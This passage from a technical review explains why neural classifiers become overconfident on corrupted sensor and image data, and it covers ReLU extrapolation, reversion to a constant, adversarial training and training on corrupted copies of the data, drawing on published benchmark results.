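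One detector first removes the 512 directions in which the training features vary most. In the remaining directions, it measures the distance from the new image to its 100th nearest neighbour among training images of the predicted class, then combines this distance with the network's confidence. In 382 of 385 combinations of image network and distribution shift, the combined score ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as confidence alone. The improvements were small. For two versions of ViT-B/16, they were 0.08 and 0.42 percentage points, with the larger gain for the version whose confidence was less reliable at separating right answers from wrong ones. Gains were also larger on natural shifts, such as unusual photographs of familiar objects, than on synthetic corruptions like noise and blur.

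The offset example suggests one limit on any such detector. An offset of 3 moves an upper-class reading to $x = 4$, far from all the training data, where a distance measure would catch it. But an offset of 2 moves a lower-class reading to $x = 1$, exactly where clean upper-class readings are, so no measure of familiarity can flag that reading on its own. A device could detect the fault only from many readings together, since their average has moved by 2.

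### Training that enlarges margins

Classifiers usually learn from one-hot labels, which give the true class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. For an example whose true class leads by a margin $m$, the two-class training loss is

$$\log(1 + e^{-m})$$

This loss falls as $m$ grows but never reaches zero, so a network that already classifies all its training examples correctly can still lower the loss by scaling up its scores. In the example, changing the margin from $4x$ to $8x$ leaves every prediction unchanged, but it cuts the loss on clean readings from 0.018 to 0.0003 and raises confidence from 0.982 to 0.9997. With a soft label, the loss has its minimum at a finite margin, and increasing the margin beyond that point raises the loss.

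Guo and colleagues gave this explanation in 2017 for why image networks of the time were overconfident. They followed a 110-layer network as it trained on CIFAR-100. After the 250th round of training, error on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but the network's probabilities for the same images got worse, as measured by NLL. Calibration error also grew with depth and width, and it shrank with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights. These results fit the explanation, but Guo and colleagues say they cannot claim causality.

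Results from later image networks make it less likely that model size causes overconfidence. Minderer and colleagues found that the best-calibrated networks were mostly those without convolutions, and that neither model size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the differences in calibration. Earlier and later networks were trained with much the same loss function, so the incentive to enlarge margins does not by itself determine how overconfident a network becomes.

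It is also a poor guide to what happens as severity increases. Doubling all the margins raises confidence everywhere and narrows the dip around the boundary. With a margin of $4x$, the lower class has a confidence below 0.9 for offsets between 0.45 and 1.55. With $8x$, the range is 0.73 to 1.27, so a test with widely spaced severities is more likely to miss the dip. But the lower class crosses the boundary at the same offset in both cases. A network can also fail without being overconfident on clean data. The radiation-detector network that was very confident on corrupted traces was slightly underconfident on clean ones.

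### ReLU networks far from the training data

Many networks use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that such networks become arbitrarily confident if an input is scaled up enough.

The proof starts from the fact that a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Its input space divides into finitely many convex regions with flat sides, and within each region the scores are $V\mathbf{z} + \mathbf{a}$ for some fixed matrix $V$ and vector $\mathbf{a}$. This also holds for networks with convolutions, residual connections, and average or max pooling.

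Take an input $\mathbf{x}$ and multiply it by a growing factor $\alpha$. The point $\alpha\mathbf{x}$ moves outwards along a straight line. Because the regions are convex, the line cannot leave one and come back to it, and because there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in one region for good. Let $\mathbf{v}_l$ be the row of $V$ for class $l$ in that last region, and let $k$ be the class whose row has the largest product with $\mathbf{x}$. The confidence in class $k$ is

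$$\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \ne k} e^{-\left(\alpha \langle \mathbf{v}_k - \mathbf{v}_l,\, \mathbf{x}\rangle + a_k - a_l\right)}}$$

Every product $\langle \mathbf{v}_k - \mathbf{v}_l, \mathbf{x}\rangle$ is positive, so every term in the sum shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows, and confidence tends to 1.

The theorem holds for almost every $\mathbf{x}$, provided that no region's matrix has two identical rows, since two classes with identical rows could stay tied however large the input grows. Hein and colleagues consider this hardly imaginable in a normally trained network. The more serious condition is that inputs must be able to grow without limit, because pixel values and sensor readings are bounded. For example, an accelerometer axis with a range of ±2 g, a mean of 1 g and a standard deviation of 0.3 g can only produce standardised values between −10 and 3.3. Normalising each window also cancels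 any change of scale, including one caused by a gain fault.

The same argument applies to a growing offset, because adding $b$ to every reading also moves a window along a straight line. Each score eventually changes at a constant rate as $b$ grows. This rate is the same for every starting window, because a ReLU network's scores for two windows a fixed distance apart can differ only by a limited amount. If one class's score rises fastest, the network eventually assigns every window to that class with confidence near 1, and accuracy equals that class's share of the data, as in the one-number example. This does not happen if the network ignores constant offsets, for instance because the weights of each filter in its first layer sum to zero.

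The theorem does not give the distance at which a network becomes highly confident, so Hein and colleagues measured it. They scaled up random noise images until an image classifier's confidence reached 99.9%. They also measured mean confidence on smoothed noise images that stayed within the normal range of pixel values.

| Training data | Confidence, test images | Confidence, smoothed noise | Median scale factor for 99.9% |
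|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.991 | 0.463 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.980 | 0.720 | 28.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.949 | 0.825 | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.751 | 0.614 | 9.9 |

Scaling the images always produced high confidence, but three of the four networks needed a factor of 8 or more. When Hein and colleagues forced the scaled images back into the normal pixel range, at least 98.7% still had a confidence above 95%. Confidence on the smoothed noise was lower than on test images in every case, but still far higher than is justified for images without any content. The smoothed noise was far from the theorem's limit, so something else must have kept confidence high.

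Hein and colleagues also trained networks to assign equal probability to every class on noise images and on the worst-case images near them. The CIFAR-10 network's mean confidence on smoothed noise fell to 0.10, and its error on ordinary test images also fell slightly. Scaling up a noise image still produced a confidence of 99.9%, but the median scaling factor needed rose from 8 to 45. They contrast these networks with radial basis function networks, whose scores are sums of terms that shrink with distance from stored training examples. Far from all of those examples, every score is close to zero, so the probabilities are nearly equal.

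A network's architecture can stop its scores from growing. Layer normalisation rescales a layer's activations to a standard mean and spread. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, proved that one such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide trained network bounded everywhere, whereas without one, outputs can grow without limit for some training sets. In experiments with small networks on one-dimensional regression problems, outputs beyond the training range levelled off with the layer and continued in a straight line without it. According to *Why Cannot Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025), the outputs of networks with the older tanh or sigmoid activations also settle to a constant near the edge of the training range.

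A bounded score can still be large enough to give high confidence. A margin of 10, for instance, gives a confidence of 0.99995. If the example's margin were $4\tanh(x)$ instead of $4x$, it would never exceed 4, but at an offset of 3 the network would still misclassify the lower class with a confidence of 0.98.

### Corruptions that imitate a class

A corrupted input can stay close to the training data but land among examples of another class, as it does with the offset of 2. An activity classifier might separate standing from running partly by how much the signal varies. Adding 0.6 g of noise to a standing window that varies by 0.02 g makes it vary as much as a running window, so a network that relies on this feature would classify it as running.

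*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives examples from images. Random black and white pixels gradually fill the gaps in a handwritten 5 until it looks like an 8. Another kind of noise turns a 4 into a 9 by closing its open top. The corrupted images contain more evidence for the wrong class, and a person might agree with the network. The benchmark can optionally keep only images that every classifier in a pool labels correctly before corruption, so any later disagreement must come from the corruption. A sensor test can use the same filter.

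*Low Frequency Noise Identification for the SuperCDMS Experiment using Convolutional Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that separates real pulses from low-frequency noise in data from SuperCDMS, a search for dark matter with very cold crystal detectors. The researchers used class activation maps, which add up a network's internal signals, weighted by their influence on the decision, to show which moments in a trace mattered. For pulses the network wrongly rejected, the influence was spread more widely along the trace, including a stretch around 5 milliseconds where noise can resemble a signal. The maps come from a few randomly chosen traces, so they illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs.

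Imitation may also explain why a network can be both stable and wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* found that networks pretrained on satellite data had a higher ECE under cloud than general-purpose ones, although the two groups were about equally well calibrated on clean images. It also measured how much corruption rearranged the features of a set of images relative to one another. The satellite networks' features were rearranged less but lost just as much of the information needed for the task. Features that stay close to their usual arrangement keep producing the usual margins. This result is hard to explain by inputs ending up far from the training data, and it shows that stable features are not necessarily a sign of robustness.

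### Evidence for a cautious answer

Not all strange inputs produce high confidence. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often move towards a constant. This constant is close to the best prediction a model could make without using its input, which for a classifier trained with the usual loss is the share of each class in the training data. A network trained on three equally common activities would drift towards a confidence of one third.

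They tested this on eight image and text datasets, with both natural shifts and synthetic ones such as rotation, blur and noise. To measure how much a test set differed from the training data, they trained a simple model to tell the two apart. The easier this was, the closer the network's predictions were to the constant, in both classification and regression.

In Kang and colleagues' explanation, a trained layer responds strongly only to features that lie along the few directions its weights emphasise. Features of unusual inputs overlap less with these directions, so they shrink at each layer, and the network's output comes mostly from its biases, the fixed numbers that each layer adds whatever the input. When Kang and colleagues set the features in a late layer to zero, the biases alone gave almost exactly the constant answer. The shrinkage appeared in networks with layer normalisation,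 with batch normalisation and with neither.

Kang and colleagues' result is compatible with Hein and colleagues' theorem because the two concern different changes to the input. Hein's theorem concerns inputs scaled up in a fixed direction, whereas Kang and colleagues mostly changed the direction of inputs of limited size, and their theory assumes that limit. In the simplified networks that Kang and colleagues analyse, ReLU networks without biases in the hidden layers, doubling an input doubles its score, as Hein's theorem would suggest. But an input in an unfamiliar direction starts with a tiny score, so it would have to be scaled up a great deal to reach high confidence.

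A classifier's confidence on a noisy sensor window depends heavily on the size of the readings. Suppose two activities have opposite patterns of 200 readings, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a linear classifier gives them margins of 4 and −4. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 20 lowers accuracy to 76%, but it also makes the margins much larger, so the classifier is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.93. If the software first normalises each window, the noisy readings shrink to a standard deviation of 1 and the margins shrink with them. The predictions stay the same, because dividing by a positive number cannot change a margin's sign, but mean confidence falls to 0.57 and the classifier becomes underconfident.

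Kang and colleagues also report exceptions. Adversarial images of handwritten digits produced larger features than clean images and moved predictions away from the constant. Impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values, had the same effects on a network that estimates age from photographs. It raised the network's age estimates, whereas blur made its features shrink. The researchers suggest that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If so, reversion fails when a corruption resembles a feature the network has learned to detect.

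Confidence can also fall below its level on clean input, as Kang and colleagues predict, and still be far too high because accuracy has fallen faster. Across 19 corruptions of CIFAR-10 images, *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reports that noise caused the most overconfidence, with confidence averaging 0.38 above accuracy. The experiments by Kang and colleagues measure how close predictions come to the constant but don't test whether they are calibrated before they reach it.

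Two papers from 2026 narrow down when each view applies. *Exactness at Inference* (2026) argues that networks diverge outside their training range, but accepts Kang's result as a counterexample and limits its claim to regression networks with unbounded outputs and no normalisation. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026) studies networks pretrained to make predictions from tabular data. It models a shift as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from an unfamiliar source, and the network gives the same set of probabilities for all of those inputs. Under the paper's assumptions, the fall in mean confidence then tracks the fall in accuracy. One assumption is that the network's confidence in its fixed answer equals how often that answer is right. A network that always predicts "walking" with a confidence of 0.4 meets this assumption if 40% of the unfamiliar windows are walking. The one-number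 classifier at an offset of 3 also gives one fixed answer, but its confidence is near 1 and its accuracy is 50%, so the result would not apply to it.

None of these tests used sensor signals like those from a watch or heart monitor. Sensor windows have fewer values than most images, and an offset or gain error directly changes the size of those values, which makes the conditions under which scores grow easier to meet.

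An engineer can use reversion by choosing the constant answer that the network reverts to. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the reward for each action, with 1 for naming the right class, −4 for naming a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. With ten equally common classes, the average reward for always naming the same class is 0.1 − 3.6 = −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. As images became less like the training data, the network abstained more often, and it received more reward than a standard classifier. This works only for corruptions that cause reversion.

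### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarial training might reduce overconfidence on corrupted input, because it teaches a network not to change its answer when the input changes slightly. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained image networks with normally trained networks of the same architectures. The adversarially trained networks were less confident in their wrong answers, on both clean and attacked images.

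They also report a mean calibration error on clean CIFAR-10 images of 0.19 for the adversarially trained networks and 0.67 for the others. A network that is usually both confident and right has a small average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.67 is too large to be an ordinary ECE. The reason may be that their definition of ECE includes an adjustable exponent, and a high exponent gives most weight to the largest gaps. The ranking of the two groups is still informative, but the values cannot be compared with ECE from other studies.

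Lower confidence in wrong answers is also easier to achieve than good calibration. Grabinski and colleagues measure overconfidence as the mean confidence on mistakes, so a network that is less confident on every input automatically scores better. They found that adversarially trained networks were not always better calibrated on clean images. They conclude that confidence identified mistakes about equally well in networks trained with and without adversarial training on clean images, on common corruptions and under an attack not used in training. Adversarial training had a clear advantage only against gradient-based attacks, which are mostly the kind used in training.

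Their comparison includes a hint about the cause. One architecture normalises its features and the weights of its last layer, which limits how large the scores can be. Its confidence was unusually low in both right and wrong answers, with or without adversarial training. Adversarial training may act similarly by making scores change more slowly with the input. If the margin in the one-number example were $2x$, clean confidence would be 0.88, but at an offset of 3 the network would still misclassify the lower class with a confidence of 0.98.

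### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations predict different curves, and mean confidence is only one of the quantities that separate them.

| Explanation | Confidence as severity rises | Predicted classes | Margins and feature sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margins enlarged by training | High from the start, with a narrow dip | No particular class | Margins already large on clean data |
| Scores growing far from the data | May dip, then rises towards 1 | One class for an offset, perhaps several for noise | Both grow |
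| Imitation of a class | Dips, then returns to about the clean level | The imitated class | Similar to clean windows of that class |
| Reversion to a constant | Falls towards the share of the most common class | The most common class, or a near tie | Both shrink |

A tester should count the predicted classes at each severity and compare them with the true counts. Bench's network, for example, labelled nearly all of the noisiest pulse recordings as atrial fibrillation, which random guessing between two classes would not produce. But imitation, growing scores and reversion can each concentrate predictions in one class, so the tester also needs the margins.

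The most useful margin is the signed one, which is the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. For the lower class in the example, it falls from 4 to 0, −4 and −8 as the offset rises from 0 to 3. Under reversion with equally common classes, it would move towards zero and stay there. Heavy noise can make most individual margins either large and positive or large and negative while their average stays near zero, so a plot of the whole distribution is safer than a mean. Plotting each true class separately also prevents a rise in one class from hiding a fall in another.

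Feature size is nearly constant just after a normalisation layer, whatever the input, so it has to be measured elsewhere in the network. Kang and colleagues multiplied the features by the next layer's weights, measured the size of the result relative to its value on training data, and tracked it through the layers.

If features grow under corruption, the tester can check whether their size keeps confidence high by shrinking each corrupted window's last-layer features to the average size for clean windows and recomputing the confidence. A large drop suggests that growing scores kept confidence high. If confidence hardly changes, the features already point towards the wrong class, as they would under imitation.

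In the published results for the radiation detector, a typical wrong answer favored the wrong class by a margin of about 11, which is hard to reconcile with reversion to an even split. We would need the class counts and feature sizes to tell whether the offset made the scores grow or made one pulse look like two.

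## Training on corrupted copies of the data

Training only on clean signals does not favor features that survive a fault, so engineers can add corrupted copies of the training windows with their labels unchanged. The ECG networks that Venton and colleagues trained on noisy recordings recovered much of the F1 score that clean-trained networks had lost. The method is called matched augmentation when the training and test corruptions are of the same kinds.

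### The training procedure

A network learns from small groups of windows called batches, and the training program adjusts the weights after each one. With augmentation, each step works as follows:

1. The program takes a batch of clean windows and their labels.
2. With probability $q$, it chooses to corrupt the batch. Otherwise it leaves the windows clean.
3. To corrupt a batch, it draws one corruption from a list and a severity from a range, then applies the formula with fresh random numbers.
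4. It computes the loss against the original labels and adjusts the weights.

Over many batches, the network minimises

$$(1-q)\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell(f(x), y)\bigr] + q\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\bigl[\ell(f(c_s(x)), y)\bigr]$$

where $\ell$ is the loss and $c_s(x)$ is the window $x$ under corruption $c$ at severity $s$. The clean share, $1-q$, keeps the network from adapting to damaged signals alone. Some programs draw a separate corruption for each window instead of one for the whole batch.

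As in testing, the corruption must be mild enough that the original label is still reasonable. Otherwise, the network learns that a weakened running window could be either running or walking.

### What the network can learn

The earlier classifier with one input number, whose clean readings scatter around −1 and +1 with a variance of 0.5, can be given a second channel of the same quality with independent noise. The correct weight for a channel with noise variance $v$ is $2/v$, so the best margin on clean data is $4x_1 + 4x_2$. If a fault raises the variance of channel 1 to 2, its correct weight falls from 4 to 1.

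| Margin | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, noise in channel 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $4x_1 + 4x_2$ | 97.7% | 89.7% |
| $x_1 + 4x_2$ | 95.7% | 94.3% |

Training on noisy copies moves the network towards the margin in the second row. With stronger noise, the weight of channel 1 would approach zero. The fault would then have little effect on the network's output, but the network would be somewhat less accurate on clean data.

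The network can avoid that drawback if it recognises the corruption. It can usually estimate the noise in a real window from the 200 readings, so it could use equal weights on clean windows and a lower weight for channel 1 on noisy ones. But this works only for faults that resemble those in training. A network that has learned to recognise a lost channel by its zeros may not detect the loss when the device's software repeats the last valid reading instead.

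Training on noisy copies can also teach a network to average readings. If the readings in a clean window are all near −1 for one class and all near +1 for the other, a single reading is enough to identify the class. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 lowers the accuracy of a network that uses one reading to 69%, while a network that averages 25 readings still gets 99% right. Averaging does not help against a constant offset, because all the readings share it.

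### Recognising driving systems from vehicle signals

Shrestha, Acharya and Papadopoulos (2026) tested matched augmentation in *Classifying Automated Driving Systems Using Telematics Data*, where the task was to identify who or what is driving a car. The four classes are Openpilot (Comma's add-on system), Tesla's Autopilot, Cadillac's Super Cruise and a human driver. The data contain about 3.4 million samples from real drives. The researchers trained on the earliest recordings from each source and tested on the latest.

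Each window covers 3.2 seconds, with 32 readings of eleven signals. Six signals vary continuously: speed, acceleration, accelerator position, steering angle, steering rate and yaw rate, which is how fast the car turns. The other five are on-off signals for the two turn indicators, the brake pedal, the brake lights and standstill.

Shrestha and colleagues compared three architectures. The GRU and the LSTM process a window step by step and carry a memory forward, while the Transformer relates the steps to one another directly. They tested six families of faults at five severity levels:

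- **Noise and drift:** independent noise plus a randomly wandering offset in the continuous signals.
- **Jitter:** a different delay for each continuous signal.
- **Correlated noise:** noise that related signals, such as speed and acceleration, partly share.
- **Freezes and flips:** on-off signals that stick or change at random.
- **Late switching:** on-off signals that change too late.
- **Contradictions:** paired signals that disagree, such as a pressed brake pedal with the brake lights off.

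Four compound faults each combined two of these families. When training the augmented networks, the researchers corrupted each batch with probability 0.85, using one of the six families at level 1, 2 or 3. They used levels 4 and 5 and the compound faults only in testing. The table gives macro F1 at level 5, averaged over seven training runs.

| Test condition | GRU, clean training | GRU, augmented | Transformer, clean training | Transformer, augmented |
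|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.927 | 0.929 | 0.940 | 0.935 |
| Noise and drift | 0.427 | 0.863 | 0.390 | 0.871 |
| Jitter | 0.912 | 0.922 | 0.922 | 0.926 |
| Correlated noise | 0.305 | 0.862 | 0.196 | 0.864 |
| Freezes and flips | 0.666 | 0.912 | 0.770 | 0.926 |
| Late switching | 0.925 | 0.928 | 0.939 | 0.935 |
| Contradictions | 0.667 | 0.923 | 0.739 | 0.930 |
| Noise and drift + freezes and flips | 0.329 | 0.832 | 0.325 | 0.847 |
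| Jitter + late switching | 0.911 | 0.921 | 0.921 | 0.926 |
| Correlated noise + contradictions | 0.276 | 0.849 | 0.170 | 0.797 |
| Freezes and flips + late switching | 0.577 | 0.885 | 0.711 | 0.914 |

Correlated noise lowered the scores of networks trained on clean data more than any other single fault. The Transformer scored highest on clean data but fell to 0.196 with this noise, below the roughly 0.25 expected from random guessing. Delays of up to half a second had almost no effect.

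Shrestha and colleagues suggest that correlated noise is so harmful because it disturbs the relationships between signals. The size of the noise could also explain the harm. By their formulas, its standard deviation rises from $0.22\sigma$ at level 1 to $0.28\sigma$ at level 5. Noise and drift together reach only $0.20\sigma$ by the end of the window at level 5, so even the mildest correlated noise is larger than the most severe noise and drift. A test with uncorrelated noise of the same size would separate the two explanations. The researchers do warn that a level may not mean the same thing for different faults.

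The damage from such noise is still surprising, because the SNR at $0.28\sigma$ is 11 dB, and the ECG system of Li and colleagues lost less than one point of accuracy at 12 dB. Part of the difference may arise because $\sigma$ is measured over the whole training set. If speed has a standard deviation of 8 m/s over all drives, noise of $0.28\sigma$ is about 2.3 m/s, which can easily exceed the real change in speed over 3.2 seconds on a highway. Each automated system also drove only its own cars, so the networks may have relied partly on small traces of the recording equipment, such as rounding, which even weak noise would hide.

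Augmentation removed most of the loss caused by corruption. The largest relative loss from a single fault at level 5 fell from 79% to 8%. The corrupted windows must therefore still have contained most of the evidence, which the clean-trained networks did not use. Scores on clean data hardly changed, and the LSTM scored 0.918 with and without augmentation. None of the three differences was statistically significant, though seven runs may be too few to detect a small one.

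The results at level 5 are stronger evidence for some faults than for others. Correlated noise is only 12% stronger at level 5 than at level 3, the highest level used in training, so the withheld levels barely go beyond the training range. The noise and drift settings are more than 50% higher at level 5 than at level 3, and the augmented networks still scored between 0.84 and 0.87.

Three of the four compound faults combine damage to the continuous signals with damage to the on-off signals, so the two parts never affect the same channel. The networks had learned to handle each part separately, but these faults combined both. This was not always easy to handle, as the Transformer dropped to 0.797 under correlated noise with contradictions. The fourth fault, freezes with late switching, affects the same channels twice, but late switching alone does almost no harm.

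### Wearable sensors

The gains were much smaller in an entry to the WEAR challenge, a competition to recognise 18 workout activities from watches on the wrists and ankles. The organisers altered the test windows with noise, scaling, small rotations and lost channels. *Sensor-Specific Transformer (PatchTST) Ensembles with Test-Matched Augmentation* describes networks trained on data altered in the same four ways, with one kind of change per batch. On the hidden test set, which came from people not in the training data, networks trained on clean data had a macro F1 of 50.98%, and those trained on altered data had 51.23%. Averaging the predictions of both groups gave 51.72%.

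Averaging therefore helped more than augmentation alone, but it doubled the number of networks from four to eight. Comparing this ensemble with eight clean-trained networks could separate the two effects. Normalisation may also have limited the gain. The training program applied scaling after normalising each window, so the networks trained partly on a change that normalisation would remove from the test data.

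Augmentation helped more when sensors failed completely. Airaksinen, Vanhatalo and Räsänen (2023), in *Comparison of End-to-End Neural Network Architectures and Data Augmentation Methods*, studied a jumpsuit that records infants' movements with a sensor on each limb. Their data covered 22 infants, about seven months old, and seven classes of movement, such as turning and crawling. During training, the program set the readings from one randomly chosen sensor to zero with a probability of 30%.

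Because the program removed one sensor at a time during training, the network had to learn not to depend on any one limb. Averaged over three architectures, this raised the F1 score by 5.5 points when one sensor was missing and by 12.5 points when two were, even though training never included two missing sensors. Scores with all four sensors hardly changed.

Airaksinen and colleagues also tried setting 30% of individual input values to zero during training. This raised the two smaller networks' scores by about 5 points when one sensor was missing and 7 when two were. It did not help the largest network even when half of the data packets were lost, but training with missing sensors did. Training on one kind of missing data can therefore help with another, though not for every network.

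The input to a newer model, MCSTN, includes a mask, an array of ones and zeros that marks each reading as present or absent. Without the mask, a missing reading replaced by zero looks the same as a real reading at the channel's mean. *Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion* reports tests of this model on Opportunity, a dataset with 113 channels. The training program removed scattered readings, blocks of time, single axes, sensor types or whole devices, and added noise separately. The table gives macro F1 in percent.

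| Version of the model | Clean | Average under failures | One or more sensor types lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 93.70 | 91.67 | 91.57 |
| Without simulated failures in training | 92.74 | 88.17 | 86.89 |
| Without the mask | 93.37 | 89.22 | 83.19 |

Training on simulated failures raised the average score under failures by 3.50 points and the clean score by about one point. It also improved every competing model, by between 0.95 and 4.64 points. When sensor types were lost, removing the mask did more harm than removing the simulated failures. A device can usually supply a mask for lost data because its software records which packets failed to arrive, but it has no such record of sensor drift.

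### Training on very heavy corruption

Tahmassebpur and colleagues have worked out mathematically what some networks learn when noise replaces almost all of the training signal. Their theory covers very wide, fully connected networks, and they checked it on small images of digits, characters and clothing. When noise replaces more than about 90% of the pixels, the network behaves almost like a centroid classifier, which compares an input with the average clean example of each class. The predicted class is

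$$\arg\max_i\; \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d} x_k\,(\bar{x}^{\,i}_k - \bar{x}_k)$$

where $x_k$ is pixel $k$ of the test image, $\bar{x}^{\,i}_k$ is its average over class $i$, $\bar{x}_k$ is its average over all training images, and $d$ is the number of pixels.

Although the network never receives these clean averages, the noise differs from image to image and largely cancels over thousands of examples, while the small signal that the images share adds up. If noise replaces a share $p$ of the pixels and each class has $n$ training examples, the signal-to-noise ratio of the class scores is proportional to $(1-p)^2\,d\,n$. Increasing the number of pixels $d$ or examples $n$ can therefore make up for heavier corruption. Experiments at 97% corruption closely matched the predicted effect of $d$ and $n$.

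This rule may work poorly for movement signals. The digits are centred, so their average still looks like a digit, but walking windows start at random points in the stride, so averaging largely cancels their peaks and troughs. The averages for walking and running could both be almost flat, leaving little except the direction of gravity to separate the classes.

Tahmassebpur and colleagues also varied the amount of corruption in the training and test digits independently. At each test level, training at a similar level worked best. Training with about 65% of the pixels replaced gave the best average result across all test levels from 0 to 100%. That average weights every test level equally, so training with less corruption would probably work better for signals that are mostly clean.

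### The circularity objection

When a network is trained on the same kinds of corruption used to test it, a high score may show only that it has learned to handle the formulas that generate them. *Sensitivity Analysis of GRU, LSTM and Transformer Encoder* (2026), which uses the same training recipe for vehicle signals as Shrestha and colleagues, calls this augmentation "eval-matched". Hendrycks and Dietterich forbid training on ImageNet-C's corruptions, so image methods such as AugMix leave them out of training.

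Matched augmentation is still useful when an engineer knows which faults will occur. If a radio link often drops packets, it makes sense to train on data with dropped packets, and a test on new recordings shows how well this worked. The objection applies to claims of general robustness, which require testing on types of corruption that were not used in training.

Good performance on new severities of a familiar fault is weak evidence of general robustness, because the network may only have to extend a pattern it has already learned. Good performance on new combinations of familiar faults is somewhat stronger evidence, especially if both faults affect the same channels. A new type of fault is a much harder test, because it may lack any signs the network used to recognise the old faults. Real faults are the hardest test, because they may not follow any formula.

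| Task | How the test went beyond the training corruptions |
|---|---|
| Workouts (WEAR) | Same kinds of corruption, new people |
| Missing wearable data (MCSTN) | Same five failure types; real gaps, but also present in training |
| Corrupted digit images | New severities |
| Infant movement | Two sensors lost instead of one; some transfer between kinds of missing data |
| Vehicle signals | New severities and new combinations |
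| Heart murmurs | A new type of noise |

The heart-murmur study shows that training on some faults can fail to help with another. In *The Vote Hides the Failure*, Ladislaus, Olatunji and Buol (2026) rebuilt two published networks that detect murmurs in heart-sound recordings. They trained the networks further on three kinds of continuous noise, then tested them on salt-and-pepper noise, which puts extreme values at scattered points in the recording.

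The extra training helped under severe salt-and-pepper noise, but when the noise affected 1% of the signal, one network, HMS-Net, was 8.3 points less accurate than before the training. This version of HMS-Net was trained only on noisy examples, most of them with strong noise, which may have made it less suited to nearly clean recordings, as the results on digits would suggest.

The size of the loss depended on the measure. The network correctly identified fewer patients without a murmur (63.0%, down from 76.5%) but more patients with one (83.4%, up from 73.7%). Weighted accuracy, which counts patients with a murmur five times as heavily as those without, fell by only 0.7 points, a difference that could be due to chance.

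For the other network, the effect of training on noise depended on how the software combined predictions into one label per patient. In each of eight comparisons, six of them with salt-and-pepper noise, weighted accuracy rose with a majority vote and fell with the network's original rule. It would therefore be misleading to say simply that training on noise made this network more robust.

None of these studies trained a network only on simulated faults and then tested it on real ones. MCSTN came closest, because the Opportunity recordings contain real gaps from sensor dropouts. Most of its tests filled these gaps by interpolation, but one left them in and marked them in the mask. In that test, MCSTN scored 91.5% and the best competing model scored 87.4%. But the researchers had retrained every model on recordings with the same kind of gaps, so the test does not show whether training on simulated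 gaps prepares a network well enough for real ones.

Testing on new fault types need not take much computing time. Shrestha and colleagues could leave out each of their six fault families in turn, train on the other five and test on the missing one. With three architectures and seven runs each, that would take 126 training runs. If each run took about 14 to 18 minutes, as they report for training on clean data, the total would be roughly 33 hours on one graphics card.

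Most of these studies also report only accuracy or F1, so they don't show whether augmentation improved confidence calibration. In the WEAR entry, temperature scaling on validation data, not augmentation, reduced ECE from 9.4% to 3.6%.

Better accuracy does not guarantee better calibration at every severity. In the two-channel example, the margin $x_1 + 4x_2$ gives correct probabilities when channel 1 has noise variance 2, as in training. On clean data, the margin is about 15% too small, so the network is underconfident. If the variance rises to 8, the margin is 60% too large, so the network is overconfident again.

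## On-manifold augmentation

Training on corrupted copies prepares a network for faults that an engineer has already listed. Another kind of augmentation adds new examples that resemble real signals, especially borderline ones such as a movement halfway between walking and running. Researchers hope that a network trained on them will be less confident when the evidence is unclear, though the main results come from clean images.

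### The data manifold

A two-second window from the three-axis wrist sensor is a list of 600 numbers, but a moving arm can produce only a tiny fraction of all such lists. The arm has mass, so its acceleration cannot jump up and down at every reading. Its joints bend only in certain directions, and gravity adds a steady pull. The data manifold is the small region of possible inputs in which real signals lie.

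A two-second window of three-axis data sampled at 100 Hz has 600 values. If arm movements contained no frequencies above 10 Hz, about 40 numbers would describe each axis, or 120 for the whole window. Anatomy and habit reduce this further. Independent noise spreads evenly over all 600 dimensions, so only about a fifth of its power falls in the 120 that movement can use. The rest changes the window in ways that no arm movement would.

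An on-manifold sample is a synthetic example that resembles a real signal, such as a window of walking data with a slightly wider arm swing. A window of walking data with static added is off the manifold, although its correct label is still walking.

Only some sensor faults move readings off the manifold. When the wearer stands still, a watch's accelerometer measures only gravity, so its three readings form a vector of length 1 g. Turning the watch changes the readings but not the length, so the new readings still match a possible posture. However, an offset of 0.3 g on the first axis changes the readings from (0.6, 0, 0.8) to (0.9, 0, 0.8), a vector of length 1.2 g that an arm at rest could not produce.

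Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, measured how far altered images stray from the manifold. They made images of letters from 1,000 fonts using known transformations, so they knew the manifold exactly. Ordinary adversarial images left it almost at a right angle, and the nearest point on the manifold was nearly always the original image. Misleading images also exist on the manifold, though they were harder to find. For an altered image $\tilde{x}$ with true class $y$ to count as one, the network must get it wrong while $y$ remains the most probable class:

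$$p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \quad \text{for every other class } y'$$

Without this condition, someone could turn a walking window into a running one and blame the network for answering "running".

### Why realistic ambiguous examples might help

The case for using on-manifold samples to improve calibration has four premises:

1. Networks become overconfident because their training data contain too few ambiguous examples.
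2. A generative model, which learns to produce new examples like those in its training data, can supply realistic ambiguous ones.
3. The soft labels of these examples are right.
4. What the network learns from them carries over to the inputs it meets in a test.

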